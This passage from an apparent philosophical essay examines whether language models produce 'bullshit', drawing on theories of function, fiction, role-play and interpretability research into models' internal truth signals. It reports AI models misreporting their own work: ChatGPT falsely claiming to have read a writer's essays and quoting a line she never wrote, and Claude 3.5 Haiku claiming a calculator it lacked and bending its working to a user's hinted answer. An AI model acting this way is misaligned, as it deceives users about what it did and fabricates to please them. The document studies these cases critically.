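The remaining question is whether the moral criticism in the word "bullshit" applies to language models. One of the Glasgow authors says in a recording for the University of Arkansas that soft bullshit is less malevolent than hard bullshit but is still concerning "because you should care about the truth". A program that is unable to care can't fail in that duty as a person or company can, so it makes little sense to blame it as one would blame a human bullshitter. The motive objection holds to that extent. Hicks and colleagues can still hold the people who build and use the models responsible for the harm, as they intended.

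### The compass

Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, but it helps people find geographic north because the field points roughly that way. A model likewise responds to patterns in text, and the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. Routledge says that how well this works depends on the training data and on fine-tuning.

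A reader commented under the column that the magnetic pole is in a different place from the geographic one, that it moves, and that compasses become more erratic near the geographic pole. These details improve the analogy. Across much of the world the error is small, and navigators correct for it with charts that show the angle between the two norths. Close to the magnetic pole, the needle is useless. Similarly, language models are dependable about Shakespeare but hopeless about the birthdays of obscure people. But users have no such chart for a language model. Navigators can also tell something is wrong when the needle swings about, whereas a single invented date looks as firm as a real one. The inconsistency in Kalai's example was visible only because the researchers asked three times.

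Hicks and colleagues already accept that ChatGPT tracks truth indirectly, so they can reply that tracking the truth is different from being concerned with it. An example from the philosopher Florian Cova, which Wyatt retells in the July 2026 talk *Output first*, supports this reply. A tourist in Nice points at a line on a menu and asks what the dish is. The waiter says it is the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence, then brings sardines in oil. The name does track the contents, since an experienced diner could guess them, but it is still natural to call the name bullshit. So showing that a model tracks truth doesn't show that its output is free of bullshit.

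A compass has no concern for north, but nobody calls it a bullshitter, because people make compasses to show direction, just as they make talking clocks to tell the time. So a lack of concern for truth is not enough to make something a bullshitter. Whether a language model is one also depends on what it is for.

### What a language model is for

In the journal article behind the column, Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, draws on two theories of function. The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of a thing is Z when

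- the thing is there because it does Z;
- Z is a consequence of the thing's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product.

By this standard, a base model's function is to predict text, since pretraining selects for nothing else. A base model that invents a birthday is therefore not malfunctioning, and Bergstrom and Ogbunu are right that its design produces such output.

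An assistant goes through more selection. Developers compare versions and release those that do well on tests and with human raters, in part because those versions give more correct answers. Giving correct answers is then one of the assistant's functions, and it fails to perform that function when it gives a false birthday. Sounding like a pleasant, well-informed person is probably another. Under Wright's theory, a thing can have several functions, so Hicks and colleagues can say that seeming human is one of ChatGPT's, but they can't infer that informing people isn't. If Kalai and colleagues are right that tests favour guessing, then guessing may also be a function, one that developers selected unintentionally. Wrong guesses would then be a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping blood.

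The Dutch philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, in a book from 2010, tie function to a *use plan*, the series of steps by which people use an artefact to reach a goal. Roughly, an artefact has a function relative to a plan if

- people have good reason to believe that it has a capacity that makes the plan work;
- its designers chose it for that capacity and passed the plan on to users.

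A lawyer might plan to ask an assistant for precedents and paste them into a brief. If the assistant has no search tool and often invents cases, there is no good reason to expect the plan to work. Supplying precedents is then not the assistant's function, and an invented case results from a bad plan rather than a malfunction. If a company sells an assistant for legal research, and tests give good reason to trust it, the same invented case is a malfunction. For a novelist who wants a courtroom scene, inventing the case is part of what the assistant is for.

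This account distinguishes features from defects quite well, and it explains how the same output can be either a feature or a defect. It is less helpful for deciding whether models bullshit, since something can be defective, as a broken compass is, without being a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues could still use the account against companies. A developer who promotes a plan without caring whether there is good reason to believe in it comes close to Frankfurt's advertiser, and one can make that charge without taking a view on what goes on inside the model.

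### Judging the output instead

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan, who replied to Hicks and colleagues in 2025, agree that models produce bullshit, but only some of the time. According to Wyatt, they make three objections. First, calling a model wholly indifferent to truth is misleading when developers have tuned it for correctness. Second, the comparison with human bullshitters is doubtful, because they could care about the truth and don't, whereas a model may be unable to. Third, a good account should separate bad outputs from good ones. Gunkel and Coghlan therefore want to look for bullshit in the text, in faults such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". Cohen also advises criticising the product, but lists fewer faults.

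Wyatt uses two cases to argue that the term "bullshit" should apply to only some of a model's outputs. In one, ChatGPT is asked for five recent articles on theories of truth and lists five that don't exist. In the other, Claude reviews a draft as a tough journal referee would and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Hicks and colleagues have to call both replies bullshit, but most people would call only the list bullshit.

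They can answer that the review was safe to use because the author could test each criticism against the draft. Somebody who can't test an answer can judge it only by the process that produced it, so a warning about that process is useful even when many answers are good. That is a good enough reason to give the warning, but not to use the word "bullshit", because "unreliable" gives the same warning without suggesting that the review was worthless.

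Looking only at outputs also creates problems. Wyatt proposes that an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. A librarian who misreads the catalogue and sends a reader to the wrong shelf has made an honest mistake, but this definition counts it as bullshit. If one of the three dates had happened to be Kalai's real birthday, it would have furthered the inquiry and so wouldn't count as bullshit, although the model had made it up in exactly the same way. Such a theory can't accommodate Frankfurt's comparison with a perfect forged banknote, which is fake because of how it was made.

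Wyatt defines *bullshitting*, the activity, as carrying out a process that produces bullshit more often than not. By this definition, o4-mini was bullshitting when it answered about three quarters of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. But the result depends on which questions are counted as part of the same process. If the researchers had added an equal number of easy questions and o4-mini had answered them all correctly, its error rate would have fallen below half, and the same model would not have been bullshitting.

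Wyatt accepts that whether a model is disposed to bullshit varies with context, and gives the example of someone asking what year Sally Hemings, a woman whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. A model is disposed to bullshit in reply if it was trained only on medical articles and has learned to answer every question, but not if it was trained on plenty of material about early American history and usually answers only when it has the information.

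So the objection to the blanket verdict still holds, even if the proposed replacement needs more work. Wyatt also allows that a better definition based on process might meet the complaints about truth-tracking and selectivity. Fisher's definition partly meets them, since it exempts answers that a system has checked, but it still classes an unchecked "Paris" with the invented birthday.

### Does the word help students?

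In Times Higher Education's *Blind faith tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*, Hicks says that the word "bullshit" might dissuade university students from using an untrustworthy technology, and reports "many more C and D marks" among first- and second-year students, most likely because of AI. But Routledge cites research in which University of Reading researchers submitted AI-written coursework on a range of courses. Markers failed to detect 94% of it and gave it grades about half a classification above the average student's. Students who depend on ChatGPT may still learn less, but low marks are not a reliable sign of its use.

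Routledge thinks the label does harm because it encourages two groups. *Prohibitionists* want to ban AI from assessments and catch students who use it, which Routledge considers futile now that students know how to disguise its style. *Diversionists* set tasks that AI can't yet do, which soon go out of date, or return to supervised exams, which may reward shallow rote learning. Routledge sides with *critical inclusionists*, who teach students how the models work and how to question what they produce. Routledge also argues that the label shuts down discussion of why students hand their work to a chatbot, and large, impersonal courses with high-stakes assessments are part of the reason.

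Some people who use the word don't fit this description, so the label evidently doesn't prevent people from discussing the causes. Cao (2025), in *Don't Be Sorry, Just Declare It*, calls ChatGPT the "Master Bullshit Artist of Our Time" and then proposes principles for students to use it ethically and openly. *Bullshit Universities* is more hostile and would confine AI skills to separate study-skills units, but it also calls for smaller classes and teachers who are passionate about their subjects, which is close to Routledge's complaint about large courses.

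Routledge promises evidence that the rhetoric is counterproductive, but the figures in the column don't supply it. For example, one survey found that 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. This shows that the practice is common, but not how any particular word affects it. A better test would be to teach two similar classes the same lesson, using "bullshit" in one and "hallucination" in the other, then count how many fabricated references each class catches.

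In place of the blanket term "bullshit", Routledge suggests *botsplaining* for confident but baseless explanations and *botlicking* for flattery. These terms are no politer, so they don't solve the problem of pejorative language. But "botsplaining" does apply to the story about John Major's pond and not to the answer "Paris".

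## The comparison with fiction and role play

Novelists make up plausible people, letters and whole families without checking whether any of them existed, and nobody calls the result bullshit. Most philosophers who have written about fiction look for the reason in what writers and readers understand each other to be doing. If the reason were instead something in the text, or in how novelists produce it, then fabrications by language models might deserve the same leniency.

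### What a novelist doesn't vouch for

The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known version of this answer. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compares a New York Times report about property taxes with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a young officer potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Both writers use their words literally, but only the journalist is making assertions. By Searle's rules, someone who asserts something

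- commits herself to its truth;
- must be in a position to give evidence or reasons for it;
- must not be stating what is already obvious to everyone present;
- commits herself to believing it.

None of this applies to Murdoch, who is only pretending to make assertions. Searle distinguishes pretending in order to deceive, as when a man pretends to be President Nixon to get past the Secret Service, from pretending without deceit, as in a game of charades. Murdoch's pretence is of the second kind. Writers and readers share conventions that suspend the usual commitments without changing what the words mean. Someone who had never learned these conventions would think she was lying. Frankfurt's bull session relies on a similar understanding among its participants.

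Searle concludes that nothing in a text marks it as fiction, since the same sentences could appear in a memoir. A text is fiction because its author intends to invoke the conventions of fiction. Those conventions need not cover everything in a book, and Searle identifies what they leave out by asking what would count as a mistake. Murdoch has made no mistake if her young officer never existed. But Conan Doyle would have made one if Sherlock Holmes walked from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, because the stories take place in the real London.

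On this account, a program without intentions can't write fiction, because pretending requires an intention to pretend. Kendall Walton's 1990 theory avoids this result. Walton compares fiction to children's games of make-believe, in which an object, called a prop, determines what the players should imagine. A doll is a prop for imagining a baby, and a novel is a prop for imagining its characters. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose. If cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story beginning "Once upon a time there were three bears", people could read it and enjoy it.

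Some philosophers still think fiction needs an author. García-Carpintero defends Gregory Currie's view that making fiction means intending an audience to imagine something. Walton's theory seems to fit language models better, since a child can enjoy a chatbot's bedtime story whatever happens inside the program. But as Voinea, Register and colleagues note in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), Walton holds that people take part in a game of make-believe only if they regard themselves as subject to its rules. Someone who mistakes a doll for a real baby, for example, is not playing make-believe.

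### One biography, three requests

Suppose that an assistant without a search tool writes this:

> Margaret Ellery (1871–1940) grew up in Whitby, studied chemistry at the University of Leeds in the 1890s and patented a blue dye that did not fade in sunlight.

Suppose also that there was no such person, and that three people receive exactly this text.

The first is a novelist who asked for a character for a short story. The novelist wanted someone imaginary, so inventing Ellery was not a mistake. If the story is meant to be realistic, though, the university is a mistake of the same kind as Holmes's impossible route. Leeds had a college in the 1890s, but it did not become the University of Leeds until 1904.

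The second is a web designer who needs a sample biography to fill a page on a museum's site until the curators send the real ones. He doesn't have to imagine Ellery. The text only has to look right and be about the right length, so the date of the university doesn't matter. But if he forgets to replace the sample, visitors to the site will read it as fact, because nothing on the page shows that he asked for a sample.

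The third user has found the name "Margaret Ellery" on the back of a family photograph and asks who she was. This user has not agreed to fiction, so every invented detail is now a mistake, and the user may spend a weekend looking for the patent, which does not exist.

In all three cases the text is identical, and the model produces it by the same process, with nothing to support the details. The requests differ, which affects the probabilities, and whether a model also registers internally that it is inventing is an empirical question. The third case is a fault because of the understanding under which the user asked. Sarah Fisher's condition about fact-seeking prompts makes the same distinction.

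In Searle's account, the author decides whether a text is fiction, but with an assistant the user usually decides, by asking for a story or for a fact. An assistant that answers the factual question with the Ellery biography is like a novelist who sends a chapter to a newspaper's news desk without saying it is fiction. A line such as "I have made up these details" would remove the deception. It would also protect the museum's visitors if the designer copied it with the biography.

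### Pretending that someone is speaking

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who use chatbots are usually engaged in make-believe, even when they ask factual questions. The pretence Mallory describes is about who is speaking, not about whether the content is true, so it does not show that the third user had agreed to fictional answers.

Mallory starts from the puzzle of why people treat chatbots' outputs as meaningful and learn from them. On most philosophical theories of meaning, words mean something only if the speaker has certain intentions, follows the conventions of a language, or has the right causal connections to the things the words refer to. Chatbots seem to meet none of these conditions, so on these theories their outputs should be meaningless. One explanation is that users are deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, drew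 this conclusion when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, even though she had watched him work on the program for months.

Mallory finds that hard to believe. If she had really thought the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was playing along and wanted privacy, much as a theatregoer can cry at a character's death without thinking anyone has died. On this view, the program's output is a prop, and the user imagines that somebody said it.

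People can use such games to find things out. Mallory gives the example of telling someone that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. The listener imagines a boot to locate a real town. If Crotone were near Milan, the speaker would be wrong, even though neither of them thinks Italy is a boot. Likewise, a user can pretend that someone is telling her about Margaret Ellery and still need the information to be true. So Mallory's theory doesn't excuse fabrications. Mallory offers it to explain how people can get knowledge from chatbots, and mentions health information as one of their uses.

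It is less clear that users need to pretend anything. Mallory applies the theory even to pocket calculators. On this view, we can use a calculator only by making believe that the marks on its screen are numerals. The same marks can be used in different games of make-believe. For example, 0.7734 is a number, but upside down it reads "hello". Most people, though, would say that they read the display without pretending anything.

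Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, defend something closer to this ordinary view by rejecting Mallory's starting point. They imagine a doctor who means to remind a child about a school test but accidentally sends the message, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", to a nurse. If the nurse carries out a medical test at four, she can fairly say she was following instructions. The doctor didn't intend to tell her anything, but the message still had a meaning. This example doesn't settle the matter, because the doctor did intend to tell somebody something, and a model may have no intentions. But if Stone and Stojnić are right that the social conventions of a language can give a chatbot's sentences their usual meanings, users can understand them without being deluded or pretending.

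This dispute matters little for fabrication, because the third user ends up with a false belief about the photograph on either view.

### Playing the part of an assistant

Mallory's theory is about what users do, whereas Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use pretence to describe what the model does. Developers can turn a base model into a chatbot by starting the conversation with a short script that describes a helpful assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then continues the text as such a character plausibly would. They suggest thinking of this as playing a role, which lets us talk about the character's beliefs and aims without attributing them to the program.

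They compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre, because it doesn't settle on a definite character in advance. Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. Someone asks a chatbot to think of an object, puts yes-or-no questions to it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user has the program generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. There was no secret object. (As they acknowledge, this is easy to change by having the model write down an object where the user can't see it.)

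The account separates three ways in which a chatbot can produce a falsehood, each with its own behavioural sign:

| What the model is doing | Example | What happens when people ask again |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | An unknown person's birthday | The answers vary widely |
| Playing an honest character with outdated or wrong information | Naming France as football world champions after Argentina's win in 2022, because training ended earlier | The answers stay much the same |
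| Playing a deceptive character | Selling a car by lying about its age only to buyers who don't know it | The answers may stay the same for one buyer but change with what the buyer knows |

The three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday clearly belong in the first row. The test is useful but not conclusive, because at a temperature of zero an invented date would look like an honest error. Shanahan and colleagues also wrote about base models, and say it is unclear how well their account applies after further training.

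The comparison with actors is also limited because an actor can stop acting. If the theatre catches fire, the man playing Macbeth can tell the audience to leave, and they will know that he means it. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a chatbot has no true voice of its own behind the role. Asking whether someone is serious normally ends a pretence, but it can lead a chatbot to fabricate more. This happened in a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, which Stone and Stojnić discuss in detail. Guinzburg had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Its comments were so vague that she asked whether it was reading the essays. ChatGPT replied that it was, "every word", and praised a line about Instagram that she had never written.

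### A medical question

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that reduces blood clotting, asks an assistant whether he can also take ibuprofen for back pain. The assistant says the combination is safe and cites a guideline that doesn't exist. In fact, taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding.

The man wasn't pretending about the ibuprofen, even if he was pretending to talk to someone knowledgeable, as Mallory could argue. By Searle's test, the answer is a mistake, and the man never accepted any rules under which it wouldn't be. Shanahan and colleagues could argue that the model was playing a medical adviser. That would make it more like an impostor who plays a doctor on a telephone helpline, to callers who want treatment, than an actor who plays one on stage to entertain people. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a user tricked into sending real money would take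 little comfort from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role.

The evidence for fictionalism is stronger where people use chatbots as companions. Voinea and colleagues quote a person who used a chatbot to imitate someone who had died and "just wanted to pretend it was really him". Another user compared her chatbot relationship to reading romance novels. Character.AI puts a notice where users type, warning that "everything Characters say is made up". These users appear to have knowingly engaged in make-believe, although a handful of interviews can't show how common that attitude is.

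Even then, people can find it hard to tell where the game ends. A woman who pretends that a chatbot is her boyfriend may still believe what it tells her about ibuprofen. Voinea and colleagues call chatbots "leaky" fiction. A novel has a cover and chapters, but a companion chatbot looks like the app people use to message their friends, remembers earlier conversations, and can discuss the user's real life. Tom Roberts, whose 2026 study is the subject of the University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence*, also argues that such characters mix the real with the imaginary. He warns that they may persuade people of false things because they are likeable and can discuss the day's news.

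Clearer labels would help with some of this. Anthony Fisher, in *Fictionalism about Agentic AI*, wants developers to tell users clearly that an AI agent is a fictional individual. The man with the bad back would then know that no one is accountable for the advice, but he still wouldn't know whether it is right. A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't turn its answers into fiction, just as a newspaper that prints corrections is still making assertions. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, similarly conclude that fictionalism offers some insight into how people use chatbots that imitate emotion but doesn't resolve the ethical concerns.

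### Five speakers compared

The table compares the model with four kinds of people who produce unsupported or false statements. The model has two rows because the answers depend on what the user asked for.

| Speaker | Concern for truth? | Intention? | Shared understanding that nobody is vouching for the content? | Later check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human bullshitter | Only where it helps him get away with it | To make an impression | No | Not by him, unless he might get caught |
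| Novelist | Only for the real background | To have readers imagine a story | Yes | Perhaps of the background |
| Actor | Not for the lines | To play a part | Yes | None needed |
| Confabulating patient | Yes | To report what he remembers | No | By relatives or from records, since he notices nothing wrong |
| Model asked for a story | Disputed, but hardly matters | Disputed | Yes | Perhaps of the background |
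| Model asked for a fact | Disputed | Disputed | No | Only if the system includes one or the user does it |

The entries on intention are disputed because philosophers disagree about whether models have mental states. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a chatbot literally has beliefs or intentions, while *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest view that models have some mental states, without claiming they have a rich mental life.

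A model that invents an answer to a factual question differs from a novelist or actor because the user hasn't agreed to any pretence. It is more like a patient who confabulates, whose listeners also take invented details as a report. People excuse the patient because he is trying to get it right. They don't excuse the bullshitter, because he isn't trying to get it right and his listeners haven't agreed to a pretence. The comparison with fiction therefore excuses models only when people ask them to invent. For factual questions, whether a model is more like the patient or the bullshitter depends on whether anything in it functions as a concern for truth.

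## Are the models indifferent to truth?

To tell whether a language model is more like a confabulating patient or a bullshitter, researchers need to find out whether it internally represents a claim as true, false or doubtful, and whether its answer would change if that representation changed. Evidence of the representation alone would not be enough, because a bullshitter may know the truth and still not care about it.

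The evidence so far suggests that models are not completely indifferent to truth. They register a good deal about their own uncertainty, but their answers only partly reflect it, and some kinds of training can severely weaken that connection.

### Reading a model's internal state

Early researchers asked the models themselves. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models answer questions and then judge their own answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues describe those judgements as partly calibrated. The models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the method.

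The weakness of relying on a model's judgement of its own answer is that the judgement is also generated text, so many researchers look inside the model instead. When a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, has 34 layers, with 2,560 numbers in each list. A *probe* is a simple program that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is right.

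Armstrong and colleagues used an even simpler method. For each of fifty questions, they recorded the model's hidden states for the right answer and several wrong ones, about two thirds of the way through the model. They used the average difference between the right and wrong answers' hidden states as a direction. For a new multiple-choice question, they picked the option whose hidden state lay furthest along that direction. On a set of science questions, this method was 66.5% accurate with one small Gemma model, compared with 44.4% for picking the option the model made most probable. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, accuracy rose from 29–40% to 72–81%.

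The team had not found a general signal for truth, although the result looks like a model that represents the truth but doesn't use it. In two of the three models compared, the directions for different tests had almost nothing in common. A direction learned from fifty labelled questions might also reflect how test writers word right answers. The paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that its authors have since moved away from their first conclusion.

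A probe of a model's hidden state can predict the model's errors just by recognising hard questions. If a model usually gets famous people right and obscure people wrong, a probe that detects obscurity will predict errors without detecting anything about the particular answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) allowed for this by comparing its probe with predictions made from the question alone, including the question's category. The probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better overall, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions alone. Both differences were within the noise.

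*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states improve error detection beyond what the visible output provides, such as the probabilities of the words. It used AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen case of one kind above a randomly chosen case of the other, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states added 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about identifiers that might or might not exist in a database, they added 0.004 or less, but that task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone predicted the Qwen model's errors almost perfectly.

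These results count against the idea that models internally represent the correct answer without outputting it, but they don't show that models lack information about their own reliability. If hidden states add little to what can be learned from the output probabilities, that may be because those probabilities, which developers can use, already reflect most of the model's information about its reliability.

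Hidden states may also carry information about whether a particular answer is right, beyond how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions of correctness once the baseline included the question's difficulty. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain because it is the same for both.

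*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* distinguishes between whether a model invents an answer and whether that answer is correct. The model's own computation determines whether it declines or invents an answer, so its hidden state must contain the difference. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent it. A man who has never met Kalai can tell that he doesn't know Kalai's birthday, but he can't tell by introspection whether "15 June" is right.

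A model can detect internal consistency more easily than truth, because checking consistency requires no facts about the world. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave Gemma 3 4B 85 statements, some coherent and others contradictory, paradoxical or unresolved. The model chose the correct label from four options only 55.3% of the time. But a probe that read the model's hidden state just before it answered separated coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance is 0.5). The model called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxes, so it seems to have detected that something was wrong more reliably than it identified the problem. All the coherent statements were controls written by Lee, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise the controls rather than coherence.

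### How an assistant holds back an answer

In 2025 researchers traced a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of units called features. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. They mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others, then tested the map by turning features up and down.

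Researchers asked a model which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, a name it had no information about. The model wrote that he plays pickleball when it was given the start of a sentence to continue, but declined to name a sport when it was asked the question as an assistant. The difference comes from a group of features that push towards "I can't answer that" and are active by default whenever the model is replying to a user. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people suppress them, and the model answers "basketball".

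When the researchers turned up the features for familiar people during the question about Batkin, the model stopped declining to answer and named a sport more or less at random. When they turned the same features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes expressed uncertainty. Other interventions did not work as expected. For instance, turning up the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to stop the model from answering about Jordan, so the traced mechanism explains only part of the model's behavior.

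One of their examples of a real fabrication involves Andrej Karpathy, whose description of language models as "dream machines" the feature view relies on. When asked to name one of his papers, the model gave a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal, but the model couldn't recall any of his papers. When the researchers suppressed the features for familiar names strongly enough, it declined to answer. It also declined, without this suppression, when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

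This mechanism tracks whether the model recognises the name, which is a decent but imperfect guide to whether it can answer. It fails most easily for moderately famous people. Humans make the same mistake when a familiar face convinces them they are about to remember the name. The false answer about Karpathy is closer to an honest error than to Frankfurt's bullshit, because the model has a check that gave the wrong result.

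A small follow-up, the Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, tried a similar intervention on a Google model. Adding the features for Jordan at double strength to a sentence about Batkin raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most probable continuation. This is weaker evidence for a general check on familiarity, since features specific to Jordan might make "basketball" more probable directly.

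### When the right answer loses

Models also give wrong answers when the right one can be read from their middle layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight models with one to eight billion parameters on 500 factual questions. They translated the hidden states in the middle layers into scores for possible answers. They counted the right answer as readable if it outscored every wrong answer in a set of up to eight of the same kind, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. In a substantial share of the failures, the right answer was readable but the final layer still scored another answer higher.

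The final layer gives every token a score, and the program turns the scores into probabilities. What matters is the margin:

margin = score of the right answer − score of its strongest rival

Suppose a person was born in Leeds, and the final layer gives "Leeds" a score of 11.3 and "London" a score of 12.0, a margin of −0.7. Probabilities grow exponentially with scores, so "London" is about twice as probable as "Leeds" (e⁰·⁷ ≈ 2). Common words like "London" can start with an advantage unrelated to the question. But removing the direction linked to word frequency rarely recovered the right answer, so this advantage doesn't fully explain the error.

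Ruscio and Thompson then raised the score of the right answer to the level typical of questions the model gets right. In most of the models, this gave the right first token the highest score in the majority of failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, because answers often take several tokens and the model got later ones wrong. Ruscio and Thompson caution that being able to read an answer from a model does not mean the model believes it. Their result fits weak recall better than indifference, because the evidence for the right answer influences the outcome but is sometimes too weak to decide it.

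A model may process false claims differently from true ones but have no way to express the difference. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a model trained only to predict classical Chinese text. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model, was 2.39 times as high for fabricated historical events as for real ones. But it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on questions it couldn't. Such expressions are often stylistic in classical Chinese, and the model had learned to use them that way.

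(Events that mixed real and invented details had even higher perplexity than wholly invented ones. The model may therefore have registered names that don't belong together, rather than falsehood as such.)

The classical Chinese model had no post-training to connect its signals of uncertainty to phrases like "I don't know". Post-training had made that connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku, though imperfectly. So whether an assistant produces such phrases depends on its post-training as well as its signals of uncertainty.

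### A calculation that never happened

The researchers who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku also describe a case they call bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. They gave the model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out. It wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a number. It had no calculator, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation inside it, although their method could have missed one.

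In another version, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it wrote 0.8 for the cosine, the value needed to reach the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its supposed working to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model computed the root correctly and reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

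This experiment is close to the test that Stokke and Fallis propose, which varies what the speaker believes and looks for a change in her reasons. Here the researchers varied the hint and looked for a change in the answer. By that standard, the truth guided the model on the square root but not on the cosine. The claim about the calculator also resembles the pretence that Frankfurt thought essential to bullshit, because it misrepresents how the model got its answer. The experiment doesn't show that the model intended to mislead anyone. It does show that the model's answers can depend on the truth for one problem and on the user's expectations for the next, so a single verdict on the model is too coarse.

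### Telling a model to bullshit

Even a model that ignores the truth on some questions may have learned the rules that govern sincere statements. One rule is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it, which is why "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd even though both halves could be true. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle in 1942. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 such sentences, attributed to a speaker named Robin. Like people, most of the models judged them less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions.

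The models also treated reading aloud differently from asserting. When Robin read the first half of the sentence from a worksheet and added a comment, models that could reason before answering accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often. The same change made only a 6-point difference for an ordinary sentence. John Searle's theory of fiction relies on a similar distinction, between saying words and vouching for them.

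But the models seemed to reach their answers by recalling the textbook case. When they reasoned in writing, the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time. Their judgements about when Robin would say such a sentence also didn't match their judgements about what her state of mind must be if she said it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers. In any case, the test concerns an imaginary speaker, so an advertiser who ignores the norms of assertion could easily pass it.

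In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) had three open models play a truth-teller, a liar, and a bullshitter who answers without regard for whether the answer is true. The models reason in writing before they answer, and each took 210 multiple-choice questions many times. Every question had four options, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The questions involved applying rules, describing what people generally think, and deciding what someone ought to do.

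The researchers also counted the tokens of reasoning each model wrote. People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and the researchers expected the models to write more reasoning when lying, too. They predicted that bullshitting would take the least reasoning, because a bullshitter doesn't need to keep track of the truth.

| Model | Right as truth-teller | Right as liar | Right as bullshitter | Reasoning as liar, compared with truth-teller | Reasoning as bullshitter, compared with truth-teller |
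|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-e4b (Google) | 99.9% | 3.7% | 11.9% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 76.1% | 2.0 times | 2.1 times |
| Qwen-3.5-9b (Alibaba) | 100% | 2.5% | 41.2% | 3.1 times | 4.0 times |

The results for lying show that the models could identify the right options, at least on questions this easy. A model that couldn't would be right about a quarter of the time by chance. To be right only about 3% of the time, it has to identify the right answer and avoid it, as Frankfurt says a liar must.

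When playing a bullshitter, the three models behaved very differently. GPT-OSS still gave the right answer most of the time. Gemma was right much less often than chance (25%), so it may have been lying, unless the wrong options happened to fit how it portrayed a bullshitter. A score other than 25% doesn't prove that a model was taking the truth into account, because Frankfurt's bullshitter may choose whatever sounds impressive rather than choosing at random.

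Bullshitting also took more reasoning than telling the truth, contrary to the prediction. This was probably due more to the instructions than to bullshitting itself. The instructions required the models to disregard the truth but also to think carefully, step by step, and some of the reasoning was about how to do both. Some was about whether the role was a test of their safety training.

Morales and colleagues did not test the models without an assigned role, and the truth-telling models almost never got a question wrong. The experiment therefore can't show whether an assistant that doesn't know someone's birthday behaves more like the truth-teller or the bullshitter. It does show that a short instruction is enough to switch these models between the two behaviors.

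### The Bullshit Index

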